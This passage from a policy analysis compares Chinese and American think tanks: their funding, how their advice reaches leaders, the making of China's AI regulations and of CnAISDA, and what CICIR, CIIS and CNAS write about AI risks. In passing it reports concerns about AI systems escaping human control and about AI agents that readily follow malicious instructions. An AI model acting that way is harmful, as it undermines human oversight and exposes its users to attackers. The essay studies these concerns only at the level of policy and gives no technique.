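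In *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the Quincy Institute also scored those 50 institutes on transparency with five yes-or-no questions, and only nine got full marks. American and Chinese disclosure have different gaps. CASS reports its hospitality spending down to a few hundred yuan but does not identify its customers. RAND names every funder that paid at least $100,000 and has released its tax return (RAND 2026), but the American Enterprise Institute reveals nothing about its donors.

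The Quincy Institute suggests that this money might explain why so many institutes supported the American war on Iran that began in February 2026, but the evidence is weak. The Atlantic Council took the most contractor money and had long favoured attacking Iran. But three other institutes that the tracker's developers criticise for promoting the war disclose no donors, so nobody can check whether contractors paid them. Contractors may also prefer to fund institutes that already agree with them. Showing that money changed an institute's views would require comparing its work before and after a gift, or comparing it with the work of similar institutes that received none.

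### Whether private money speaks for society

Western critics often treat state funding as the main fault of Chinese institutes. Hayward quotes a 2014 article in *The Economist* arguing that the party does not really want independent think tanks and that the most influential ones write for a small official audience. The danger is that this arrangement "rewards advisors who tell the emperor what they already think". The academy's accounts lend this some support, because it lists explaining the party's theory first among its research achievements and so is unlikely to spend much of the fund on work that disputes that theory.

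Hayward objects to the assumption that an institute outside the state speaks for the public. American institutes need donors, political access, publicity and a scholarly reputation, and this limits what they are willing to question. Hayward also cites research on British health policy that describes institutes meeting ministers and corporate donors in private, with no public involvement, and learning which ideas officials would accept.

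Hayward then identifies entrepreneurs as a source of private money in China. Many had foreign degrees, and they had begun to fund institutes and take posts in them. The China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a high-end institute, got most of its money from its members' fees and donations. Its members included people from multinational companies, and several chief executives served as vice chairs. Such donors can have influence without editing reports, by declining to support institutes whose past work goes against their interests. Hayward therefore expects research on workers' rights, or on farmers' rights to their land, to attract less corporate money than research that favours free markets.

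This is a good argument against treating private money as a sign of independence, but a much weaker defence of state money, because the state has interests too. A farmer whose land a local government wants to sell may get no more help from a state-funded institute than from a corporate one. Much of Hayward's evidence concerns careers, such as those of Chinese economists who trained at Chicago or Yale, and does not show a donor changing a finding. Hayward had spent three years as a researcher at Hu's institute, which probably made the interviews franker but may also have encouraged some sympathy. Private institutes made up only about 5% of Chinese think tanks in 2013.

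Unirule is the hardest case for this argument. A 2014 article in CICIR's journal pointed out that Unirule had accepted more than two million yuan from overseas in 2008, and warned that institutes with such funding might adopt a "Westernized" outlook. Hayward added that Unirule had close ties to the Cato Institute, an American free-market institute that wanted China to privatise rural land. He accepted that the official pressure on Unirule was censorship, though he thought Western reports missed a real Chinese concern about corporate power. But if foreign or corporate money had been the main problem, the authorities could have banned the donations or made Unirule publish them, instead of closing it in 2019.

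Chinese scholars disagree about who should fund think tanks. Ren Yuling, a counsellor to the State Council, argued that government money stifles institutes' independence and asked for tax breaks for corporate donors. Wang Huiyao and Miao Lu of CCG, a private institute with a stake in the question, called in 2017 for more varied funding and pointed to American rules and practices that keep a single source from dominating. Wang Shaoguang and Fan Peng preferred to keep institutes inside the state but spread them across ministries and regions, so that different interests could reach the central leadership.

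In 2009, Xue Lan, now the dean of I-AIIG, and Zhu Xufeng warned that an alliance of officials and corporations was taking over policymaking in China and might absorb the think tanks. CNAS's donor list is an American example of the same risk.

The institutes also disagreed about foreign money. Hayward expected the defence ministry to oppose all foreign funding, and private and university institutes to want it. One scholar opposed a ban because it would mislead outsiders into thinking the government controlled the think tanks.

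## How advice reaches decision makers: interviews and traced cases

Chinese institutes do much of their policy work in papers that the public never sees. An official asks a question, an institute answers it in writing, and if a leader likes the answer, it may appear later in a regulation or a speech. Outsiders usually see only that regulation or speech. They learn about the earlier steps from interviews, some old surveys and a few cases in which researchers worked backwards from a published result.

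### From a question to a rule

The usual route has five steps, and a paper can drop out at any of them.

1. A leader or ministry asks for advice, sometimes with money attached. Grünberg and Stec give the example of a study on urban transport. Leaders also ask for help with speeches and for background before they meet foreigners.
2. The institute writes an internal report, which circulates only among officials. The national high-end think tanks have an advantage here, because their work can go to the top leadership.
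3. A leader who reads the report may write a comment on it, called a *pishi* (批示). The comment can approve a proposal, pass the report to someone else or order more work.
4. A ministry or the institute does what the comment asks.
5. The result appears in a regulation, a plan or a speech, usually without any mention of the institute.

Hu Angang of Tsinghua briefed the leadership on major United Nations and World Bank reports and what they meant for China. Li Keqiang, then premier, reportedly signed some of this work. Such a signature proves that a leader saw a paper, which most institutes can't show, but not that the paper changed what the leader did.

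Pishi have nevertheless become a measure of an institute's relevance, and Grünberg and Stec say that institutes and universities now compete for leaders' attention as a result. A simple count would treat a comment that started a new law the same as one that asked a colleague to look at the report. An institute that wants a high count does best to write about whatever already worries the leadership. Long-term work on a danger that no leader has asked about is unlikely to earn many pishi. Loss of control over AI was probably such a danger ten years ago. Outsiders can't check the counts, since the reports and comments are normally secret.

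Experts also meet the leadership in person. The Politburo, the wider body that includes the Standing Committee, holds study sessions where specialists lecture its members. The lecturers have included university professors and researchers from government institutes. The April 2025 session was only the second on AI. The official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

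Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, see this as a sign that the scientists and policy experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing Xi. That is possible, but the party had already set the goal of an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, so officials may have been adding detail to an earlier decision. The scientists could also have influenced that decision, but a readout is not enough to establish their influence.

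### What surveys have measured

The main survey of how Chinese institutes work is more than twenty years old. Zhu Xufeng (2011), in *Government Advisors or Public Advocates?*, combined 2004 survey data on 301 think tanks in 25 provinces with a 1998 index of each region's "knowledge development". The index was based partly on scientific papers and patents per person, years of schooling, and telephone and internet use.

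Zhu set out to explain why some institutes mostly advise officials while others argue their case in public. Zhu found that an institute's connections with government and the knowledge capacity of its region each influenced this choice, and that their effects differed between the two types of institute in the study. An institute's location therefore matters as well as its ownership, which is a useful correction to the three types in the MERICS report.

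The survey, however, measured what institutes do, not whether officials took their advice, and it came a decade before the party's 2015 rules on think tanks. Much may have changed since then, as one of Zhu's examples suggests. In 2005 the DRC, an official institute, publicly reported that China's health reforms had largely failed. Newspapers took up the finding, and according to Zhu the episode eventually led to a new round of reforms. At the time, Unirule, which the authorities later closed, was doing commissioned research for the Ministry of Construction and city governments.

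Asking institutes about their influence has a weakness, because their directors know how many reports they sent but not which one changed an official's mind. The official may have read ten others on the same subject. Zhu's later book, *The Rise of Think Tanks in China* (2013), compares seven prominent institutes but also relies on a survey of think tank leaders. In *Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, Glaser and Saunders (2002) treated the pathways analysts use separately from the sources of their influence. This distinction is useful because a report can reach a leader and have no effect.

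### How outside ideas entered two AI regulations

Sheehan (2024) avoided this problem in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, by starting with two finished regulations and looking for earlier appearances of their terms and requirements in state media, scholarship and company reports. Sheehan also spoke to advisers who had helped with the drafting. The first regulation, signed in December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in their feeds. The second, signed in November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", roughly what is now called generative AI.

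Sheehan describes the process as a four-layer funnel, which also appears in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). Events create a need for policy, and party ideology determines how officials understand that need. Scholars, institutes, journalists and companies then argue over what to do, and the bureaucracy writes the text. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

In both cases the state wanted to act before any institute had a detailed proposal. The dispute over algorithms began in December 2016, when the founder of ByteDance said that its popular news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that algorithms made editors even more necessary. Regulators later had the app removed from stores for three weeks. The party wanted to decide which stories people saw, and that aim did not depend on advice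 from think tanks.

In early 2019 the internet regulator, the CAC, asked an AI industry alliance to set up a technical committee. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee drafted a pledge for companies and technical requirements for recommendation systems, and it collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. By 2020 the alliance was offering companies a certificate based on the requirements for news apps. CAICT also led the alliance, so it was helping the regulator think about future rules while its alliance certified companies on the same subject.

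The CAC knew a lot about controlling online content but much less about the technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one meeting ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials. According to Sheehan, the agency may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, other ministries and the public, and back to the ministries before publication, so a clause written by an expert may not appear in the final version.

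Sheehan could trace some provisions much more firmly than others:

| Provision | Earlier source | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets | Labour sociology, then a magazine exposé in 2020 | Strong: drafting advisers named the exposé and the outcry over it |
| Ban on using algorithms for unfair competition | The market regulator's campaign against large platforms | Fairly strong: the ban appeared once that regulator had co-signed |
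| The term "deep synthesis" | A 2020 report by Tencent's research institute | Moderate: state media had never used the term before, but its route to the drafters is unknown |
| A registry of algorithms | A law scholar's proposal in 2016, and New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies | Weak to moderate: an expert raised New York's directory during consultations |

The rule on workers began with research on food couriers. Sociologists had spent years surveying couriers whose apps used algorithms to set their delivery times and pay. One of these sociologists was Sun Ping of CASS, whom Sheehan places at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on this research for a long article on couriers who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to meet their deadlines. The article caused a national outcry. The State Council called for better algorithms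 the following July, and the CAC's draft in August included protections for workers.

No public record shows that an internal report or a pishi played any part in this. The sociologists' work reached the regulator through a magazine and millions of angry readers. The CAC also censors online discussion, so it notices public anger unusually quickly. Scholars and journalists could argue the couriers' case, but the police often detained couriers who led strikes.

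Tencent's research institute had more mixed success. It argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific word that gave a useful technology a bad name, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term but defined it broadly enough to cover AI-written text and image enhancement. Regulators had mainly worried about face-swapping, so Tencent may have helped bring far more of its own business under the rules.

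Sheehan's evidence shows that outsiders can add to a Chinese AI regulation and change its vocabulary, but not how often they succeed. A study that starts from finished rules misses the proposals that officials ignored, and there may be hundreds of those. Both regulations also deal mainly with online content, on which the party was already determined to act, so they are an easier test of outside influence than catastrophic risk from frontier AI would be.

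### The making of CnAISDA

A small group of Chinese scientists was worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. The concern first appeared prominently in policy in 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee. In 2023 several leading Chinese scientists signed international statements on extreme risks, including a one-sentence extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

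Britain invited China to its November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts then wanted one too, and at a Beijing conference in June 2024 several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to the American physicist Max Tegmark. A month later the party called for a safety supervision system. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, so the call was not a clear order to prepare for loss of control, but supporters of an institute could cite it.

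Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September, he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a similar body.

During this period IAPS reviewed public sources to find out which Chinese bodies with government links were already doing the same kind of work as the British and American institutes. It divided that work into three functions and recommended five bodies as the most promising counterparts.

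| Function | Bodies that IAPS recommended | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research and evaluations | CAICT; Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, both |
| Safety standards | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | No |
| International cooperation | I-AIIG at Tsinghua; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yes (I-AIIG through Tsinghua) |

IAPS also listed Shanghai AI Laboratory under international cooperation, although it found few examples of such work there. China already had people who could do most of a safety institute's job, but it lacked a single body that foreigners could contact. This was a disadvantage in November 2024, when ten members, including the EU, launched an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts went to some of the meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety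 institute?* (2025) found it unclear whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had been slow to create an institute.

I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch of CnAISDA in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi's special envoy, though Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, describes the official delegation as low-key. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, publicly championed CnAISDA and said it had government support.

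CnAISDA's eight founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The new safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not among them, although Zeng, who runs the one in Beijing, is one of CnAISDA's listed experts. CCID, which belongs to the industry ministry, stands out because it had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to run the administration, or to represent industrial development among the safety specialists.

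A network suited the government because it avoided having to choose one institution over the others. The network also cost very little. Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, while CnAISDA launched with no visible budget or staff of its own and used Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

Its main task is to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Its founding document proposes the United Nations as the central forum, scientific agreement on "red lines", and ways to stop the spread of dangerous models. The English version also asks countries to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten humanity. The Chinese version asks for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The organisation's name also differs, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Both differences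 are small, but in each case the English wording is more likely to please a foreign safety researcher.

### What it has done since

CnAISDA held several panels with foreign experts at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. It also reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese developers had signed in December 2024 through the industry alliance linked to CAICT. The new version put slightly more weight on frontier risks and international cooperation. But some original signatories were missing, most notably DeepSeek, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

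A year later, on 18 July 2026, it organised a closed-door meeting at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, listed misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI. Other speakers presented work on safety tests and a scale for rating safety practices. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) states that CnAISDA will keep advancing research on evaluations and promoting safety standards, as well as talking to foreigners.

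That is a wider role than it began with. Yet the presenters came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and they described testing done by those two members. The participants were still discussing what position and role a safety research institution should have. After 17 months, CnAISDA is a well-connected convener, but there is no public sign that it can require a company to do anything.

This history depends on a small group of researchers. The IAPS survey, the Carnegie study and the AI Frontiers article share authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the Carnegie study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, and its account of the membership matches DigiChina's.

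### Reasons to doubt the experts' influence

An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think it did so mainly to gain a place in international discussions. In AI Frontiers, they concluded in 2025 that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action and that frontier safety remained secondary to economic growth. The government's backing helps to explain how CnAISDA came to exist, but the government could support a body to speak for it abroad and still not follow its advice on domestic policy.

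The first draft of TC260's technical standard for generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", such as AI deception and help with biological weapons. The committee later began turning this document into a more authoritative national standard, and the first draft of that version left those risks out. IAPS does not explain why. The drafters may have thought that such risks belonged elsewhere, since the committee's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework does cover loss of control.

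Scholars have had more success when their advice suited the government's economic aims. After an intense debate, the final 2023 regulation on generative AI was milder than the draft and gave equal weight to development and *anquan*. Some scholars have drafted entire AI laws, but these drafts have no legal force. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers still largely see AI as powerful but governable. Leaders who hold that view have less reason to act on Yao's warnings than on proposals for faster growth.

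Debate among Chinese experts has some effect on policy. The couriers' clause is good evidence of this, and CnAISDA would probably not exist without the people who pushed for it. But the effect is clearest in the details of rules that officials already wanted. On frontier risk, the experts have won a platform and some official language, but have made much less progress on binding requirements.

### Western routes

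Commissioned research is the route most similar in the two systems. A Pentagon office that pays RAND for a study and a Chinese leader who asks CASS for one both choose the question and read the answer first. The main difference is what the public can read afterwards.

China has no close equivalent to congressional testimony. US congressional committees question experts in public and publish their statements, so anyone can compare what an institute recommended with the law that followed. The nearest Chinese counterpart is a lecture to the Politburo, but the public gets only a readout. Western institutes like to count their committee appearances, but such a count is as poor a measure of influence as a count of pishi.

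Researchers in Washington also bring their ideas into government by taking government jobs, as Jason Matheny did when he left Georgetown's technology centre for the White House. Chinese academics such as Xue Lan can advise the state without leaving their universities, which gives them access to officials but not the authority of a White House post.

Press campaigns are more common in the West. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, says American think tanks help educate the public and enrich debate in the media, as well as making policy better informed. The couriers' case shows that publicity can work in China too, at least when state media join in and the target is a company rather than the CAC itself.

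An American institute that fails to persuade one agency can try Congress, the press or the other party. That openness also makes the policies it wins easier to reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set out much of his administration's AI policy, and President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025. The founding director of the American AI Safety Institute resigned soon afterwards.

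## What the security and foreign ministry institutes publish on AI

CICIR belongs to the Ministry of State Security and CIIS to the foreign ministry. Their public writing on AI may differ from what they tell their ministries, but it shows which dangers their researchers will name publicly. Four CICIR texts from December 2024 to June 2026 describe the danger quite differently. The differences seem to depend more on the author and audience than on the date.

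### CICIR's writing from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the head of the office of CICIR's national security research centre published an essay on AI in the journal *Contemporary China and World*. The centre studies Xi's "holistic view" of national security, which extends well beyond military and intelligence matters. According to *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, the official list of security domains has kept growing and now includes data, food, energy and biology. The essay presented AI as the newest and most dynamic domain.

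Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises the risks in the essay. Several would be familiar to a Western safety researcher: attackers can fool a model with specially designed inputs, nobody can fully explain a model's decisions, and people can use AI to make deepfakes or weapons for cyberattacks. The author also listed disruption to society and the risk that China would develop AI more slowly than other countries. A Western paper on AI safety would usually leave out that last risk, though one on national security might well include it. The word *anquan* covers both AI safety and national security, so a Chinese author can put them in one list without changing topic.

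If falling behind is itself a danger, slowing AI down weakens security as well as costing money. The author rejected "development first, governance later" and proposed governing earlier while still developing the technology. The proposals included keeping AI away from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, making models easier to interpret, and taking legal action over AI-driven cyberattacks. The author also wanted a new AI governance institution under the United Nations.

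The essay's author acknowledged that scientific innovation can trigger catastrophes, but did not explicitly discuss loss of control. The author used the official phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", which people can use without taking a view on whether humans might lose control. The author expected AI safety to be a key area of work for five years because the party had included it in its July 2024 decision. This suggests the essay was for Chinese officials and scholars who needed to know what the decision meant in practice.

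Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Li Yan, head of CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, named two global dangers from AI in a 2025 interview about competition with the United States. One was that people could lose control of advanced systems that learn by themselves, a danger the UN secretary-general had compared to pandemics. The other was that great powers could misjudge each other because AI increased uncertainty, and that without working crisis channels they might be unable to stop the resulting confrontation.

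Li was also very critical of Washington. Li said American military planners had included cognitive warfare, or attempts to shape how people in another country think, since 2015, and that politically slanted AI models were making it subtler and extending its reach. Li accused the United States of trying to contain China as it had once contained the Soviet Union and Japan, and described China's response as technological self-reliance, an open economy and supervision of risks. The two parts of the interview fit together awkwardly, because crisis management requires some trust in the other side and Li gave readers little reason for any. But the warning about loss of control did nothing to strengthen the case against America, so it is easier to take as sincere.

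Concordia AI works on AI safety, so its summaries may give such passages more space than the originals do. But it noted in its summary of the 2024 essay that the essay did not mention loss of control, which is reassuring.

The third text, *The Great Changes in the World and the Way for China and the US to Coexist*, came out on 13 May 2026, the first day of President Trump's visit to China. In it, a group at CICIR's Institute of American Studies argued that the order that followed the Cold War had collapsed, that nothing had replaced it, and that the last few changes of this kind had come after great wars. They concluded that China and the United States needed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability".

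AI was one area where the group wanted to build this stability. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, they cited the International AI Safety Report on how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing. Their example was Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. They warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems. They argued that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards an effective response.

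The day after the essay appeared, Xi proposed "constructive strategic stability" to Trump as the new definition of the relationship. Trump endorsed it, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). The two presidents also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. By 22 May CICIR's journal had also published an article on the concept by Da Wei, the director of CISS. One day is too short for an essay to change what a president says at a summit, so CICIR's researchers almost certainly knew that the phrase was coming, and they may have helped to prepare it. The essay is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted Americans to hear that week, but weaker evidence of what CICIR would have written without a summit.

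CICIR's tone was very different three weeks later. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), written in English for the website China-US Focus, is about the same Anthropic model. This Li Yan was director of the president's office at CICIR and may not be the person who gave the 2025 interview, because different Chinese names can share an English spelling.

Anthropic had limited Mythos to trusted users, including the American and British governments and companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google, because it feared misuse. The June article called this an "exclusive AI club" meant to preserve a technological lead. It argued that China needed its own technology because its national security would be in grave danger if other countries cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards. The article also blamed America's "laissez-faire, capital-first approach" for letting a few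 companies decide where AI was going. It argued that China could do better by regulating AI as the technology developed, and could offer this approach as an example to the world.

Li reported Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos but did not suggest what the company should have done instead. A general release would have given the same tool to anyone who wanted to attack a Chinese bank or power grid. A better answer to the complaint about exclusion would have been to ask Anthropic to share the flaws it found with the software's maintainers, in China and elsewhere. The article did not mention people losing control of AI.

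### What changed and what stayed fixed

Between 2024 and May 2026, CICIR went from omitting loss of control to calling it one of two main dangers, and then to presenting it as a reason for China and the United States to lead together. CICIR may have become more worried as the models improved, but the three texts came from different parts of the institute, which study national security doctrine, technology and the United States, and the June article dropped the subject again. The safer conclusion is that some people at CICIR take loss of control seriously and can write about it publicly, at least when writing about global risk or relations with the United States.

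CICIR's researchers also changed their position, or their emphasis, on who should lead AI governance. In 2024 they named the United Nations, in May 2026 China and the United States, and in June "multilateral coordination and cooperation". The May position suited the occasion, an American president's visit, but it was unusual because Chinese diplomats normally present AI governance as a matter for all countries, and many developing countries would dislike an arrangement between two powers.

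The emphasis on technological strength barely changed from 2024 to 2026. The 2024 paper warned of falling behind, the 2025 interview recommended self-reliance, and the June 2026 article called for "independent and controllable" technology. All three also supported some form of regulation alongside development. The 2024 paper treated "development first, governance later" as a mistake to avoid, while the June 2026 article described it as a mistake the West was making.

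### The ministry's own warnings

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI in the magazine of the CAC, China's internet regulator. Caixin carried the opening of the article on 13 September. Chen began with Xi's instructions, translated into English by Cowhig (2026). The first describes AI as a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the driving force and security the baseline. Chen was therefore warning about a technology that the leadership wanted to develop further.

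Chen then set out six risks, which the financial news site JRJ reproduced. The last column of the table below lists the closest point to each risk in CICIR's public writing.

| Risk in Chen's article | Chen's examples | Nearest point from CICIR |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread political rumours | Deepfakes (2024), cognitive warfare (2025) |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | AI-driven cyberattacks (2024), Mythos (May and June 2026) |
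| Spying and leaks | Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products | No obvious match |
| Technological monopoly | Export blacklists, control of standards, closed models | Falling behind (2024), the "exclusive AI club" (June 2026) |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Unexplainable models and social disruption (2024) |
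| Warfare | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Great-power misjudgment (2025), a loose match |

None of the six points is about loss of control. The closest is about responsibility for automated decisions, which is a much smaller problem. Xi had raised loss of control in public two months earlier, so the subject was not taboo. In a speech on 17 July, he called for AI to remain under human control and for timely improvements to the measures that prevent loss of control, according to Xinhua.

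The ministry's job is a more likely explanation. The ministry looks for hostile people, and five of Chen's six risks involve a foreign government, a spy, an attacker or a propagandist. A model that escapes human control without an enemy behind it doesn't fit easily into that work. Chen's April article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, took a similar approach and treated technology as a contest between great powers. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the article's six categories of threat, including foreign-backed subversion, espionage and separatism.

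Chen's first risk is much less prominent in CICIR's texts. He feared that hostile forces would use cheap generated text and video to weaken the political system and its ideology in a country that, by June 2026, had more than 500 million users of AI products. The May essay also listed dangers to information and social security, but as possible results of losing control of AI, whereas Chen was worried about people who had full control of their AI and were using it against the party.

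The CICIR group cited Mythos in May as a reason to cooperate with the United States, the June article cited it as proof of American exclusion, and Chen cited it in September as a sign that hacking was becoming an automated industry. Each use has some basis in fact, because a model that finds software flaws in bulk is dangerous to everyone and gives its owner an advantage.

At least in public, the institute does not simply repeat its ministry's views, but it is harder to tell whether the two disagree. CICIR's May essay was for a summit with Americans, while Chen was writing for Chinese officials who regulate the internet. The ministry could agree with both texts and use each where it would be most useful. Both also treat American export controls as a security problem for China, which may matter more in negotiations than the differences between their lists.

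### CIIS and the foreign ministry's case

CIIS researchers have written about AI mainly to defend China's record. In *中国AI威胁论* ("the China AI threat theory"), Xie Hui (2026) replied to a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American national security, and to a Reuters investigation into China's preparations for using humanoid robots in war.

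Xie, an assistant research fellow at CIIS, accepted that military AI raises serious safety, ethical and legal problems, but said that a robot that can run and box is a long way from a weapon, because an army would still have to prove it reliable, settle on a design, connect it to other systems and deploy it. Xie pointed out that Reuters itself had found no evidence of armed humanoids in active Chinese units, and that the US Army was exploring military humanoids too. Xie argued that if military AI is risky, the same standard should apply to every country, and that governments should discuss human control, misjudgment, responsibility and international law together.

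The argument about robots is sound within limits, but earlier in September Chen had inferred a threat from a capability in much the same way, when he treated American models that can find software flaws as a serious danger to Chinese infrastructure. His case was stronger, because such a model is much closer to practical use than a boxing robot. Even so, Xie's rule would require asking whether Chinese models with the same abilities are equally dangerous to others.

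Xie also argued that treating every advance as a threat would create more distrust and leave less room for talks on safety. Xi had asked countries in July to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, so Xie was applying his position to two new cases. The article's evidence of Chinese responsibility was a list of official documents, from a 2021 paper on military AI to the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026. Xie did not discuss whether companies follow the framework.

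CIIS then worked with CAICT, the industry ministry's technical institute, on a longer account of Chinese policy. *中国的人工智能行业治理* ("China's AI industry governance"; CIIS and CAICT, 2026) describes the values, institutions, priorities and practical experience behind that policy, and what it means for the world. A financial website listed the report on 28 October. The partnership makes sense because CAICT understands the rules and technical standards, and CIIS knows the foreign officials who might want to hear about them.

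The two institutes say they wrote the report to promote international exchange on AI rules. In the introduction, they refer to "risks and challenges" of many kinds without naming one, call China a responsible major country, and say it has kept improving its laws and regulations, policies and systems, rules for applications, and ethical guidelines. Xinhua had listed the same four items in the same order in its July commentary on Xi's speech. A foreign official could use the report to learn how China describes its system, but would need other evidence to judge how well it works.

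The shared wording makes CIIS's public AI writing more predictable than CICIR's. The foreign ministry negotiates for China and would gain little if its own institute published doubts about Chinese AI policy during those negotiations. CIIS may still have views of its own, since much of its research is not public.

### The CNAS report on Chinese AI

In June 2026 CNAS published *Red Lines*, a report by Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology. Remler opens by calling advanced Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security".

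Remler identified seven developers with powerful models: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. According to the extracts in The Washington Times (2026), the models pose a risk to the United States in two ways. The party can use them directly, for example in cyberattacks, censorship, espionage and influence campaigns. They can also spread around the world because they are cheap and anyone can download and run their open weights, and other countries may then come to depend on them. Remler considered offensive cyber operations the most immediate danger.

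The report gives at least one figure that other researchers could check. Remler wrote that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, so this is a serious fault. It shows that outsiders can easily hijack the agents, which is bad for Chinese users too, but it does not show that the party directs the agents. Chen's article contains a similar complaint about popular open-source agents nicknamed "Lobster", which is that outsiders could remotely seize the agents' control of a user's device.

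After such a stark opening, Remler made fairly modest requests, asking the American government to publish risk assessments of advanced Chinese models and give more detailed warnings about cyber threats. A CNAS commentary in Just Security (2026) was also cautious in August, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. It opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and asked for better evidence.

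Remler complained that the Chinese companies set prices to undercut their American rivals, some of which donate to CNAS. Those donations are not evidence that the donors influenced the report.

### Whether the two sides mirror each other

Remler and Chen list very similar dangers: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, espionage, and their own citizens or allies relying on the other country's AI. Writers in each country have also accused the other side of haste. A CNAS commentary in Foreign Affairs (2023) warned that Beijing's desire for quick progress had led to disaster before and could do so again with AI. CICIR's June 2026 article made a similar charge against American companies.

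The resemblance is weaker on access to models. Remler objected that Chinese systems were too easy to obtain, while CICIR objected in its June article that an American system was too hard to obtain. Each objection suits the companies of the country it came from. Chinese developers win users by giving models away, while the leading American companies sell access to theirs, and the difference between the objections may well come from these business models.

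Remler's argument has no clear counterpart to CICIR's warnings about loss of control. Remler sees the most significant risks from Chinese AI as coming from the political system that builds and uses it. Such a danger gives Washington a reason to defend itself, but little reason to work with Beijing. CICIR's group described a danger that could come from either country's models. It also asked the two countries to lead together, though this was an easy offer to make when writing for a summit.

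The institutes also have different relationships with their governments. Remler came from the State Department, yet he could publicly ask the government for assessments it had not published. CICIR's 2024 proposals built on a decision the party had already made, and the May essay used Xi's phrase a day before Xi did. American readers could also easily find the opposite view. When some officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese models, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said people should use excellent open models. In September 2026 Xie and Chen applied different standards to foreign and Chinese technology, but Xie did not mention the minister.

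Some of the mirroring also comes from the choice of texts. A report about the threat from Chinese AI will resemble a security minister's article about threats from American AI. Researchers at Carnegie have written about the same International AI Safety Report that CICIR cited in May, and those two texts would probably seem much less adversarial when compared.

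## What the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publishes on AI

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is large enough to publish a range of views on AI. Its best-known text on the subject is a draft law. Other CASS scholars have argued for narrower laws first or called for official talks with the United States, and a website for the academy's Marxist research has published an essay on AI as a source of state power.

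### The Model AI Law and its rivals

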